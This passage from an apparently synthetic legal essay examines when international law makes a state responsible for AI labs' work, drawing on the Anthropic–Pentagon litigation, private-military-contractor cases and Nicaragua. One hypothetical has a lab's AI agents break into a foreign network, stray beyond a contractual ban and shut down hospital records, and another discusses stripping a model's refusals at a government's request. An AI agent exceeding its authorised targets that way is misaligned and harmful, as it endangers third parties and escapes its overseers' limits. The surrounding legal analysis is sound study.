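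The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the other designation, upholding it by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for its opinions on regulating AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In April, the court had refused to suspend the designation during the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

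The two courts applied different laws, and the wording of those laws probably explains part of the gap between them, since an American supplier is much harder to describe as an adversary than as a person who might interfere with a product. But the courts also read the same events differently. An Anthropic executive had asked another company about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. The D.C. Circuit saw this as a dispute that left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Judge Lin noted that Anthropic had done nothing to stop the use and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to it.

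On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The case was still open in November. For now, Lin's order blocks one designation, but the other is enough for the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its systems.

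By then the Pentagon had largely replaced Claude anyway. Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work, including everything on Palantir's Maven Smart System, had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whoever made it. With several labs competing for the same work, the Pentagon can more easily do without one that insists on its own limits.

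Neither court held that a lab must sell on the government's terms. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a lab may refuse "any lawful use", but it risks losing its defense business.

### Operation and security

Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it lacks access to deployed models, a point that ended up undisputed in the California case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic only hands the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor and cannot change it afterwards. Its usage limits for the Pentagon were therefore only written promises, since Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly whether users followed them.

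This finding is compatible with the D.C. Circuit's point about restrictions built into Claude. After delivery, a model may keep refusing what it has learned to refuse without further action by the company, even though Anthropic cannot step in during an operation to enforce a contract term.

OpenAI seems more involved in running its model, because it agreed in its published terms to keep operating safety software around the model. How involved it is in practice may depend on the oversight section, which is redacted.

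The government sets the security conditions that a lab has to meet. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025, the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, approved Claude for cloud systems that hold sensitive unclassified data. Less than a year later, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a security risk.

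Huamani reports that in a July 2026 hearing, the government's lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would physical hardware. The argument has some force, because nobody can inspect a large model part by part, but it applies equally to every lab's models. The government conceded this when it accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also pointed out that the government never explained why its own pre-deployment tests would miss hidden faults.

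These clearances and approvals protect government secrets and data. Guarding a lab's trained models on its own computers is a separate matter, and the lab makes most of the day-to-day decisions about it.

### Work for intelligence agencies

Much less is known about what the labs have agreed with intelligence agencies. American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work show it was willing to allow some intelligence collection as well as analysis. Most of the other evidence is about who has access to which model.

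In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered to selected organizations for defensive cybersecurity. It briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use the model. According to news reports cited by Judge Lin, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, began deploying it around the same time. Anthropic also put substantial resources into securing critical software at no cost to its national security customers. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by June, parts of the NSA had lost access to a later version, Mythos 5, because of the dispute. None of this shows what the NSA used the model for, or whether it asked Anthropic to change anything.

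### National AI projects

A national AI project is a state-led program that funds or directs advanced AI development by private labs. The nearest American example is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump established by executive order on 24 November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. Its main aim is to apply AI to problems in fields such as energy and materials, rather than to build a frontier model.

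The state directs the work. The order makes the Secretary of Energy responsible for the mission, under the general leadership of the president's science adviser. The Department of Energy proposes the scientific challenges and operates a shared computing platform that uses its national laboratories' supercomputers and data. The government owns most of these laboratories, but universities and companies manage them under contract.

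An executive order cannot appropriate money, so the department must pay its share from funds Congress provides. Ownership of the results is less settled. The order required the department to write policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets, including for discoveries from AI-directed experiments. In December 2025 the department announced that it would collaborate with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each lab's obligations, and what it may keep, depend on the agreement it signs.

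The British government has chosen a looser arrangement. In July 2025 it signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI to explore using AI in public services, investing in computing infrastructure, and sharing technical information with the UK's AI Security Institute. The memorandum is not legally binding, and the government would need a separate contract to buy anything from OpenAI.

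## Delegated authority: when a lab does the government's own work

Under Article 5, which deals with delegated authority, an injured state doesn't have to show that the government controlled the company. The contracts leave the labs a good deal of freedom, but a government can't avoid responsibility under this article by arguing that it doesn't make a lab's daily decisions.

It has to show three other things: that the company's work was an exercise of governmental authority, that the state's law had empowered the company to do it, and that the company was acting in that capacity when it caused the harm. The International Law Commission's example of contracted prison guards meets all three conditions. Confining people is a public power, and the firm's contract and the prison regulations give the firm that power. A guard who beats an inmate during a cell search is acting in a governmental capacity,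 even if no official has visited the prison for months. The firm's guards would not be acting in that capacity if they beat someone while guarding a supermarket.

Most Chinese PMSCs are state-owned, according to Ghahremani (2025) in *Symposium on PMSCs*, but the Commission does not treat the state's share in a company as decisive either. A state-owned Chinese lab and a wholly private American one would therefore face the same test.

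The injured state bears the burden of proof. Moya recounts that James Crawford left it to the claimant to show that its injury came from the use of public powers. Maddocks thinks this may be easier than proving control. It would still be hard in a case about secret work, because the injured state might never see the contract it needs.

### What counts as governmental authority

Nobody has settled what "governmental authority" means in Article 5. Britain and Germany asked for clearer guidance when the International Law Commission was drafting the article. Moya writes that Crawford declined to define the term because what people regard as public power depends on the society, its history and its traditions. The Commission instead offers four things to consider: what the powers are, how the state confers them, what they are for, and how far the company must account to the government for using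 them.

Maddocks finds only the content of the powers useful for deciding whether a company's conduct counts as the state's. A state can confer a governmental task by contract as easily as by statute, so the way it does so reveals little. The purpose of the powers is too broad a test, because public purposes include schooling and the post as well as policing. Using accountability as a test can give the wrong answer. Hannah Tonkin, a UN lawyer whom Maddocks quotes, argues that the case for attribution is strongest when a government authorizes a company to do something and then fails to hold it to account.

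History is also an unreliable guide to which tasks are governmental. In 1971 Roberto Ago, who devised the basic structure of the Articles, gave public transport and postal services as examples of public tasks that a state might entrust to private persons. Few lawyers would call them governmental today. If the test were what governments do for themselves, each new outsourcing contract would shrink the state's responsibility a little. For some of what the labs do, such as training language models, there is no history of government work to consult.

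Maddocks proposes asking five questions about the particular task:

1. Is it governmental by its nature, as law enforcement and offensive combat are?
2. Would a company need the government's permission, because it could not lawfully do the task for a private client?
3. What is the context? This includes the location, the link to military or other government activity, the people who benefit, and any tools or information the state supplies.
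4. Does the task involve greater powers than ordinary citizens have, such as a power to constrain or regulate other people?
5. Does the company do it in the public interest?

Answering yes to either of the first two questions may be enough to establish governmental authority, while answering no to both only makes it less likely. Maddocks would first divide a company's work into separate tasks and ask the questions about each one, because a firm that interrogates prisoners may also cook their meals.

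In practice, it often helps to compare the work with what a contractor could do for a private client. A contractor may collect published information for anyone who pays, but it needs the state's permission to gather intelligence by intrusive methods that might break privacy laws. Supplying an army with equipment is ordinary commerce. Maddocks treats software sales the same way, citing the $775,000 the FBI spent on spy tools from a firm called Hacking Team. On this view, a company that sells hacking tools to a government is doing ordinary business, but one that does the hacking for the government is probably exercising public power.

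The test comes from the law of state immunity, which determines when one country's courts may hear a claim against another. Crawford thought the law of immunity and the law of state responsibility should be consistent, but the British government told the Commission that a test developed for immunity would not necessarily suit responsibility.

Writers disagree most about support work. In *Privatizing War*, which Maddocks cites, Lindsey Cameron and Vincent Chetail conclude that logistics, catering, reconstruction and deliveries are not governmental, even though an army in the field needs them. Maddocks, following Tonkin, would count as governmental many of the services that a contractor provides to soldiers or officials in a conflict zone. She has some support from English judges, who held in immunity cases that schooling and medical care for American military personnel at US air bases in Britain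 were sovereign activities because of the setting.

The narrower view fits the text better, since an army cook has no public power over anyone. Maddocks also gives the harder example of a contractor who maintains and defends the computer network behind a country's air defenses. Maintaining networks is normally commercial work, but she thinks the close link to military activity probably makes this governmental. A lab that kept a model running inside a missile-defense system would be in much the same position. But a lab whose chatbot helps Pentagon staff with paperwork on GenAI.mil would not be doing governmental work, at least on Cameron and Chetail's view.

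*Bloody Battlefields, Clean Hands?* (2026) proposes a newer test based on function alone. It argues that Article 5, properly interpreted, contains an "inherent-to-state" standard, under which a state would be responsible for a PMSC's conduct whenever it employed the company for functions that are inherent and exclusive to governments. The paper presents this standard as existing customary law and as a way to close the gap left by tests of dependence and control, which it considers unsuited to how states now use such companies.

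The standard would stop a government from escaping responsibility by leaving its contractor alone. Its weak point is the word "exclusive", because a government could argue that intelligence analysis no longer qualifies after decades of buying it from companies. Combat and policing would probably still qualify. For much of what a lab does, Maddocks's questions are more useful because they also cover whom the work serves and what the state supplies.

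### American rules as evidence

The United States has its own rules reserving certain tasks, called inherently governmental functions, for officials. Tiefer (2013), a law professor who served on the US Commission on Wartime Contracting in Iraq and Afghanistan, cites a 1998 statute and a 2011 policy letter. According to Maddocks's summary, the letter covered any function "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. Two of its five broad categories were military or diplomatic action to protect the country's interests, and decisions that significantly affect private persons' life, liberty or property. Its 24 examples included combat, security work that could easily turn into combat, and the direction and control of intelligence operations.

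An international tribunal would have good reason to treat such a list as evidence against the United States, because the Commission accepts that what counts as governmental depends partly on the society concerned. If the US government tells its agencies that only officials may direct an intelligence operation, and an agency then lets a lab direct one, the government can hardly describe the lab's work as ordinary commerce.

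The list is much weaker evidence in the government's favor. The American rules identify what an agency may not contract out, but Article 5 applies to work a state has already contracted out. In the Commission's own example, guarding prisoners is an exercise of governmental authority even though the state hired a private firm to do it. So although American agencies may hire contractors to analyze intelligence if officials direct the work, that permission does not make the analysis private.

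One country's list could not set the standard for other countries, either. Ago thought it would be absurd to hold one state responsible for a public function and excuse another because it had given the same job to a separate institution. In 2010, a UN working group on mercenaries produced a much broader list of inherently state functions, which included espionage, intelligence and the transfer of knowledge with military applications. By that standard, Google would be doing the state's work when it told the Pentagon about adversaries' AI tactics. But the working group consists of independent experts, and its list does not bind governments.

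### When a contract is enough

Article 5 covers a company doing a public task only if the state's law empowered the company to do it. A contract is not itself a law, but Crawford, quoted by Maddocks, says that functions may be "lawfully conferred by public contract", in which case the law that permitted the contract counts as the empowering law. The Commission's example of prison guards supports this view, since the guards work for a firm under contract.

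An injured state therefore has to find the source of the official's authority to sign the contract. In Britain the government can make contracts under its executive powers without a statute, while France has passed legislation on outsourcing public functions. Maddocks would accept any instrument that is valid under the country's own law, including a regulation, an operating license or a concession.

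It is less clear how specific the instrument must be. The Commission wants specific authorization, but Crawford did not think the law had to define the company's role exhaustively. Maddocks agrees with Crawford, mainly because few delegations would otherwise be detailed enough. In her view, a contract for guards should identify the people or buildings they protect, the equipment they may use and whether they may use force, but it can leave out the daily patrols and the rules of engagement. By analogy, an intelligence contract with a lab should describe the kinds of target and the permitted methods but need not name every computer.

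Crawford's word "lawfully" creates a difficulty when an agency breaks the American rules by hiring a lab to direct an intelligence operation. The agency arguably had no power to delegate the task, so on a strict reading the government's own illegal act would put the lab's conduct outside Article 5.

Maddocks argues against that result. Her main example is the Shabbiha, civilians whom the Syrian government armed and used against demonstrators, apparently without any basis in Syrian law. She thinks a state that positively empowers a private group should answer for it, even without a lawful delegation. Japan made a similar point during the drafting and suggested deleting the reference to domestic law. The International Court of Justice has described Article 5 in two judgments without mentioning the domestic law requirement. As early as 1925, a tribunal held the United States responsible for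 the conduct of the crew of the Zafiro, a merchant ship working as a navy supply vessel, because of the ship's service and purpose.

The text of Article 5 weighs against all this. Crawford considered removing its reference to domestic law but kept it, reasoning that Article 8 already covered people who act for a state in fact. A cautious tribunal might follow the text. Still, a government would be in an awkward position if it pleaded its own illegality, since the Commission says elsewhere that states cannot use their internal law to escape international responsibility.

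Some companies do work that resembles the government's without a contract. Microsoft carried out six operations against botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, before it began working with the US government on them. Maddocks doubts that such conduct is attributable to the state when the state hasn't decided to delegate anything. Knowingly ignoring the conduct doesn't empower the company to act for the state, though it may breach the state's separate duty of due diligence.

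Maddocks thinks the case for empowerment grows stronger the more a company depends on government help. The security firm Mandiant, for example, reportedly had the benefit of US intelligence when it publicly accused China of cyber espionage in 2013. A lab that used its own model to disable a hacking group's servers would normally be acting for itself. But if an intelligence agency had supplied the addresses and the means of access, a tribunal might find that the agency had empowered the lab.

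### Whether a prototype agreement qualifies

Congress has authorized the Pentagon by statute to make prototype agreements, so they have a legal basis even though they fall outside ordinary procurement rules. Crawford's test is whether the state lawfully conferred public functions, regardless of the purchasing procedure it used.

The main obstacle is the content of the authority granted. A power to pay for prototypes does not obviously include a power to delegate intelligence or police functions. The readable parts of the 2025 agreements describe what the products are for, such as improving military decision-making, and do not permit a lab to detain anyone or break into anything. They are also much vaguer than the guarding contract Maddocks has in mind.

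The public parts of the agreements therefore probably don't bring the four labs under Article 5, though the redacted items on the Pentagon's purchase list might. A later order could assign a lab a particular operation and describe the targets and methods in detail, and that order would matter far more than the agreement's title. The government might then object that a power to develop prototypes does not extend to live operations, which would again raise the problem of unlawful delegation.

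### Labs behind another company's platform

A lab may have no direct government contract for the work because its model is part of another company's product, such as Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maddocks writes that a subcontractor's conduct is potentially attributable to the state if the main contract provides for subcontracting.

The law is less clear when the main contractor brings in another company on its own initiative. In Maddocks's hypothetical, a state authorizes one PMSC to operate military equipment, and that company passes part of the work to a second, which the state never empowered. If the state stops the arrangement as soon as it finds out, it can argue that the second company's acts are not its own. That argument is weaker if the state knew about the arrangement and tolerated it.

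A government that had vetted the lab and tested its model, as the United States did with Anthropic, would struggle to claim that it didn't know. But the state's consent cannot give a subcontractor public powers that the main contract doesn't contain. If Palantir only supplies a platform that officers operate, it has no governmental authority to pass on, and Anthropic has merely supplied part of a product. The result could be different if an agency hired a platform company to spy on foreign phones and let it bring in a lab to run the software. The lab's part in the spying could then be attributable to the state, even though the lab had no contract with the agency.

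### AI agents in a foreign network

Suppose an intelligence agency wants to know what a foreign telecommunications company is building for its country's army. It hires a lab under a contract that allows the lab's AI agents to enter the company's network and copy documents. The lab runs the agents on its own servers, and its staff choose the methods. The agency supplies a list of targets and some stolen passwords, and it receives the documents.

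The task is probably governmental by nature. Maddocks puts intelligence gathering in that category, and one of her examples is collecting information about terrorist threats by cyber means. Spying on a company is a less obvious case, since businesses sometimes spy on each other, but the target here is military information.

The need for permission is clearer. Breaking into a computer system without authorization is a crime in the United States under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and in Britain under the Computer Misuse Act. Many countries forbid even the victims of an attack to break into the attacker's network, which is known as hacking back. Some commentators want governments to approve a list of firms that may hack back, and Maddocks thinks those firms would then probably be exercising governmental authority. A lab that breaks into a network that was not used to attack it needs the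 state's permission at least as much.

The lab's location matters little because its agents work remotely. Everything else about the context suggests that the lab's conduct counts as the state's, since the work serves an intelligence agency, the documents concern a foreign army, and the agency has supplied the targets and passwords.

The lab also has greater powers than an ordinary citizen, because it is allowed to do something for which anyone else could go to prison. The lab doesn't command or regulate people, but Maddocks gives those powers only as examples. The remaining question, whether the work is in the public interest, adds little, because the agency would say it is, and a government could say the same of nearly everything it buys.

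So the intrusion would very likely be an exercise of governmental authority. Because the contract describes both the targets and the method, it would satisfy the requirement of legal empowerment if the law allowed the agency to use contractors for such operations. The lab would also be acting in its public capacity while the agents collected documents for the agency. If its staff used the same agents to steal a rival lab's model for themselves, the theft would be private conduct.

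Attribution would not prove that the state had broken the law. Britain maintains that no specific rule of sovereignty forbids interference in another state's computer networks, and when Maddocks wrote in 2019 most states had taken no clear position. A breach would be much easier to show if the agents damaged equipment. The injured state would also have to trace the intrusion to the lab and connect the lab to the agency, which is difficult when the contract is secret and the injured state doesn't want to reveal its sources.

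### Training a general model

By contrast, Article 5 does not cover the same lab's training of a general-purpose model, even if the Pentagon pays for some of the work. Any company with enough money and chips may lawfully train such a model and sell it to private customers, and training it gives the lab no power over anyone. The model may well benefit the public, but so do many ordinary commercial products. A version adapted for the armed forces, such as Claude Gov, has a closer military link but is still mainly a product that the company supplies. Maddocks takes the same view of a company that sets up a computer network for an army.

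This is a serious limitation for an AI agreement, because a government would probably not be responsible under Article 5 if a lab trained a forbidden model under one of its defense contracts. The injured state would instead have to prove that the government had instructed the lab or had effective control, meaning control over the specific operation.

A law requiring labs to get a government license to train the largest models might seem to change this, because they could no longer train them without the state's permission. Maddocks reasons this way about the armed guards that several governments allowed on their merchant ships in 2011 to protect against Somali pirates. She concludes that the guards exercise governmental authority because nobody could use weapons to protect those ships without authorization.

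That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the International Law Commission's commentary, under which it is not enough that a law "permits activity as part of the general regulation of the affairs of the community". A driving license does not make a motorist an agent of the state, and a license to train models would not make a lab one. The state has to give the company some of the state's own work.

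### Analysis, targeting and safety testing

Much of what governments might ask of a lab, such as intelligence analysis, falls between breaking into networks and training a general model. Maddocks lists such analysis alongside intelligence gathering as governmental work, yet any firm may study published satellite photographs for a private client. She would still consider the government link when a contractor analyzes open sources for the state.

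The source of the material and the use of the results should therefore matter. A lab's staff would probably be exercising governmental authority if they used a model to study intercepted calls and sent their conclusions to officers planning a raid, but probably not if they summarized foreign newspapers for an embassy. When officers run the model themselves, the analysis is already the state's own conduct, so Article 5 isn't needed.

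Recommending targets is closer to combat. No company could lawfully choose bombing targets for a private client, and Maddocks notes that private individuals may not even advise local militias in an armed conflict without state approval. If a lab's employees ran a model and sent commanders a ranked list of targets, their work would very likely be governmental, even if an officer approved every strike. The strike would be the state's act whether or not the lab's work was governmental. Attributing the lab's work to the state as well would matter if the injured state complained about how the lab compiled the list, for example because the lab's staff had ignored warnings that the data was out of date.

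Safety testing is usually private conduct. A lab that checks its own model for dangerous abilities is doing what any careful manufacturer does, even if it reports the results to the Pentagon or forecasts the risks of its next model. But if a law appointed one lab to test other companies' models, with power to demand access and block a release, that lab would be regulating those companies on the state's behalf, which is a typical case for Article 5. The Commission had such cases in mind when it mentioned privatized state corporations that keep regulatory functions.

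### When a lab exceeds its authority

Suppose the contract for the foreign network forbids the lab from touching hospitals. The agents find a connection from the telecommunications company to a hospital, follow it and shut down the hospital's records. The government objects that it expressly prohibited this.

The protest would fail under Article 7, which covers a body with delegated authority even when it ignores its orders. The International Law Commission adds that this holds even if other parts of the government have disowned the conduct.

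Part of the reason is practical. When Italy asked for Spain's view during a dispute with Peru in 1898, Spain replied that any other rule would invite abuse, because there would usually be no practical way to prove whether an agent had acted on orders. Article 5 would also lose most of its use if a breach of contract ended attribution, because, as Maddocks observes, hiring states rarely authorize the abuses that contractors commit.

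She cites a close parallel in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. A state empowers a company to defend government networks by passive means only, but the company hacks back against an intruder. The attack is attributable to the state because it was incidental to the company's defensive work. The same reasoning would cover agents that strayed into a hospital while spying on the telecommunications company.

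Usage limits therefore can't protect a government from attribution under Article 5, whether the lab or the government wrote them. A clause against attacking hospitals would help the government recover its losses from the lab, but the hospital's country could still hold the government responsible. Moya expects this rule to make hiring states supervise their contractors more closely.

The act must still be connected to the public task, and an employee's conduct is private if it is far enough removed from that task. In doubtful cases involving a guard, it matters whether he was on duty and relied on his uniform. In 1929 a claims commission held Mexico responsible for two army officers' shooting of a Frenchman who had refused to give them money, because the officers had used their official status and the means that came with it.

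Software has no uniform, so the nearest equivalents in the hospital case are the agency's passwords and its list of targets. If the agents used those passwords to reach the hospital, the connection to the public task would be strong. It would be very weak if an employee copied the agents onto a home computer and used them to rob a bank.

Repeated misconduct can make the distinction unnecessary. According to the Commission, conduct may be so systematic or recurrent that the state knew or should have known about it and should have stopped it. An agency that received daily logs of the agents leaving their assigned targets, and did nothing, could not easily dismiss the hospital incident as the lab's private conduct.

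## Instructions and control: when a contract directs what a lab does

Article 5 probably doesn't cover a lab that trains a general model for the Pentagon, but Article 8 might, because it doesn't require the lab to exercise public power. Under Article 8, a state can be responsible even for ordinary commercial work if the injured state can link that state to the particular conduct that caused the harm.

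### Instructions, direction and control

The International Law Commission accepts proof of any one of the three possible links named in Article 8. The simplest is an instruction, which is an order or request to do a certain thing. *States’ International Obligations to Control Private Military & Security Companies* (Tonkin, 2009), a doctoral thesis, explains that an instruction is enough even if the state doesn't supervise the company afterward. The thesis cites press reports that the CIA hired Blackwater contractors in 2004 for a secret program to find and kill al-Qaeda leaders. If the CIA hired them to do the killing, they were acting on its instructions, but the reports left open whether they only helped with training and surveillance.

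Control concerns the state's hold over an operation while it is under way, so an injured state can prove it without finding an order.

Direction is the least studied of the three grounds in Article 8, which also covers instructions and control. Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, describe it as a continuing relationship in which the state leads and guides a private group without giving it express orders. Their example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked an Iranian nuclear plant, although no one has proved which state was behind it. An early draft of Article 8 required "direction and control", but the drafters changed "and" to "or" to avoid narrowing the article.

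For both direction and control, the Commission requires that the state directed or controlled the specific operation and that the wrongful conduct was an integral part of it. Under the 2025 prototype agreements, the labs and the Pentagon repeatedly refine the models together. A long working relationship of this kind could help to prove that officials guided a particular piece of training, but it would not be enough by itself to meet the Commission's test.

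### The operatives and the contras

The leading case on Article 8 predates the article. In the early 1980s the United States backed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's Sandinista government, and Nicaragua sued. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986. The United States had withdrawn from the case by then, so nobody cross-examined Nicaragua's witnesses, and the judges relied partly on press reports.

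The court treated two groups differently, although the United States had paid both. One was a small group of Latin American operatives whom the CIA called "Unilaterally Controlled Latino Assets". In early 1984, mines exploded in and around three Nicaraguan ports. The court found that the US president had authorized a government agency to lay them, and that the people who laid them were paid by the agency and acted on its instructions. US agents supervised them and provided logistic support. The operatives also attacked oil installations and a naval base, using speedboats and guns supplied by the US government. US agents helped to plan and direct these attacks. The court held that both the mining and the attacks were acts of the United States.

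Even here, the court required evidence for each incident. It set aside an air attack on Managua airport because nothing showed that the CIA had planned it, although the rebels had reportedly bought the plane from the agency.

The contras were a much larger force. The United States largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organized their main group. Edgar Chamorro, one of the group's former leaders, swore that the CIA had chosen or approved its commanders and given it tactical orders. The CIA told the group not to destroy farms and crops in 1983, then told it to destroy them in 1984.

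The International Court of Justice rejected Nicaragua's argument that the contras' killings, kidnappings and torture were American acts. It held that even a "preponderant or decisive" American part in financing and training the contras, choosing their targets and planning their operations was not enough, because the contras could have committed the abuses without American control. Nicaragua had to show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place.

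The court also distinguished having power over a group from using it. In May 1983 a congressional committee had concluded that the United States could control the contras only by stopping its aid. The court accepted that the contras' dependence on this aid gave the United States the potential to control them, but it lacked the evidence to find that the United States had used this potential to run their strategy and tactics. Similarly, a government does not control a lab's work merely because it could badly damage the lab by canceling its contracts.

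In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed a looser test, overall control, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. Under this test, which applies to organized armed groups, it is enough that a state supports the group and helps plan and supervise its military operations. But the tribunal was deciding whether a war was international, not whether a state was responsible for its allies' crimes. The International Court of Justice has twice reaffirmed effective control since then, and Tonkin considers the matter virtually settled. Chen and colleagues report that some scholars prefer overall control for cyber operations, where states often work through deniable groups, but they think it is too early to call this the law. The looser test would be of little use against a lab anyway, because a lab is not an organized armed group.

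### Control over a contractor's operation

Most PMSCs are more independent than the contras were, since they have their own management and can work for other clients. Tonkin therefore gives more weight to a state's role in a single operation than to its general support for the company. She looks at who selected, planned and paid for the operation, and who set its goals. A contract may also specify how guards must train and what weapons or equipment they carry, and the company risks penalties or termination if it doesn't comply. In her view, a detailed contract does much to establish effective control.

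If the contract is broad, Tonkin looks at how the contractor is supervised in the field. American contracts usually name a contracting officer to administer them. That officer may have a military representative in the field who deals with the contractor every day, and under some contracts the local commander can add new tasks within the budget. Tonkin thinks such arrangements, together with the contract, would be sufficient if officials put them into practice.

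Tonkin's conclusion depends on what counts as one operation. In a 2007 case about the Bosnian genocide, the International Court of Justice required state instructions or control for each operation in which violations occurred, but it did not say how large an operation could be. Tonkin would treat a contract for one activity, in one area and for a limited time, as a single operation, such as a contract to guard a compound for six months. The combat contracts of Executive Outcomes and Sandline were so broad that each might have to be divided into several operations.

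Tonkin's approach favors injured states. A contract is mostly a plan, and the Nicaragua judgment held that even a decisive part in planning the contras' operations was not enough for attribution. Chen and colleagues describe a stricter standard, under which the state must control the operation from beginning to end and keep the power to frustrate it. On that standard, a detailed contract is useful evidence, but officials must also control the work as it happens.

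Their example of effective control could easily involve a lab. A state secretly hires a software company to put malicious code into a program that other countries use widely. The state oversees the software's production and ensures that the company distributes it to the intended targets.

An ordinary service contract gives the state much less control. Suppose a ministry pays a company to protect convoys on a certain road and lets it choose the guards, the vehicles and the response to threats. If a guard shoots a bystander, the ministry did not order the shooting or run the operation. The shooting might be attributable to the state under Article 5, if guarding the convoy was an exercise of public power, but probably not under Article 8.

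The Russian company Wagner's work in Mali shows why each operation needs its own assessment. According to Ghahremani, Malian soldiers led some joint operations, while Wagner commanded others or acted alone. In one alleged incident in 2023, Wagner fighters were about to execute around thirty men against the instructions of Malian commanders, and stopped only when the defense minister intervened. Ghahremani treats this as evidence of Malian control, but it is also evidence that the commanders on the spot had lost control. A tribunal might have disagreed with Ghahremani if the minister had intervened too late.

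### What an AI contract orders

A useful test for each part of an AI contract is whether the lab could have fulfilled it without the conduct that caused the harm. If so, the government probably bought a result and left the method to the lab; otherwise, the government ordered the conduct.

The statement of work, which describes the task, could count as an instruction if it is specific enough. The broad aims in the 2025 agreements are too general to count as instructions to do anything in particular. Tonkin thinks a contract that requires interrogators to use procedures amounting to torture would count as an instruction, without a separate order for each prisoner. By the same reasoning, if a statement of work required a lab to train its models on intercepted private messages, every training run that used them would be on the state's instructions.

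Milestones set dates for progress and payment, but the timing of a payment doesn't prove that the payer directed the work. Nicaragua argued that the United States must have decided when contra offensives happened, because each one followed new American funding. The court replied that an offensive may have had to wait for the money, but this didn't prove that Washington had provided the money in order to launch it. Likewise, a payment due when a lab demonstrates a working prototype does not direct the lab's training methods. But if a payment is due when the lab completes a training run of a stated size, the contract calls for that run.

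The technical specification is the part of a contract most likely to contain real instructions. It may describe how the product must perform or how the lab must build it. The "minimal refusal rates" that the Pentagon sought from OpenAI were a performance requirement. A lab could meet it by changing the training data, rewarding the model differently during training or removing a filter. If the lab used stolen data, that would be the lab's own choice. But the lab's freedom to choose a method makes no difference when the law forbids the result. If a treaty banned models that help people make nerve agents, a contract for such a model would be an instruction to break the treaty.

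Acceptance tests take place after the lab has trained the model, so they let the government reject the model but not control its training. The wording of any changes it then requests also matters. The lab can choose the solution if the government complains that the model makes too many mistakes in Persian, but not if the government demands that the lab retrain it on a particular set of documents.

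The terms on permitted uses mainly limit what the customer may do, so they seldom instruct the lab to do anything.

Daily requests can matter more than the formal documents. If an officer asks a lab to run its AI agents against a named server that night and the lab does so, it has acted on the state's instructions, however vague the contract is. This should hold even if the government objects that only the contracting officer could order work, because Article 7 covers officers who exceed their authority.

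Vague orders are harder to classify. Tonkin discusses legal scholar Carsten Hoppe's example of an official who tells an interrogator to get a prisoner to talk "by any means necessary". She agrees that this order is enough to make the resulting abuse count as the state's conduct, because it authorizes abuse even though it names no method. She is less sure about an order to a guard to shoot anyone who looks "suspicious", since the guard might take this to mean only people who look like combatants. An agency's order to a lab to get into a foreign network whatever it takes would be close to the interrogator's order. A request to "improve coverage" of the network would probably not be enough.

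### Control over use and control over the lab

The Pentagon now wants "any lawful use" terms in all its AI contracts. If a lab hands over a model and no longer operates it, these terms give the state control over how it uses the model but no control over the lab. What officers do with the model is already the state's conduct under Article 4, and the terms do not determine what the lab trains next or how.

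The argument is weaker if the lab runs the model itself. OpenAI said that its system for classified networks would run only in the cloud, with cleared OpenAI employees involved. Suppose a lab with a similar arrangement had a contract requiring it to carry out every lawful request from its military customer. Each request would be an instruction, although the clause itself would not be, because it doesn't identify any operation. The government could hardly say that the lab had acted on its own initiative in carrying out such a request.

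The clause could also affect the model's design. If a model kept refusing a lawful task, the Pentagon might rely on the clause to demand that the lab retrain it. The lab might reply that it had promised not to forbid the use, but hadn't promised a model that would cooperate. If the lab then removed the refusals at the Pentagon's request, it would be acting on the state's instructions, whether or not the contract entitled the Pentagon to make the request.

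A government could point to the word "lawful" in the contract and say that it never authorized anything illegal. This would not help if an official had asked for the act that broke a treaty. Even if the act was legal under American law, a state cannot use its own law to excuse a breach of international law. If no official had asked for the act, the clause would be only a general permission, and the injured state would need other evidence.

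Pressure can also be evidence of direction. In a 2005 trade dispute, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body reasoned that a government directing a private body will usually use some form of threat or inducement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with both a ban and compulsory supply in February 2026. If the company had retrained Claude in response, his threats would have been strong evidence that the state had directed the retraining. Anthropic refused, so there was no directed conduct to attribute to the state.

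### A lab that exceeds a training cap

Suppose the parties to a treaty promise not to train any AI model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations, but don't promise to restrain private companies. A lab with a defense contract from one of those states then trains a model that exceeds the cap. Whether the state has breached the treaty depends on whether the lab's conduct is attributable to it.

The total number of operations in a training run can be estimated from the number of model parameters, which are the internal values that training adjusts, and the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. If the model uses all its parameters for every token, the run takes about six operations per parameter per token.

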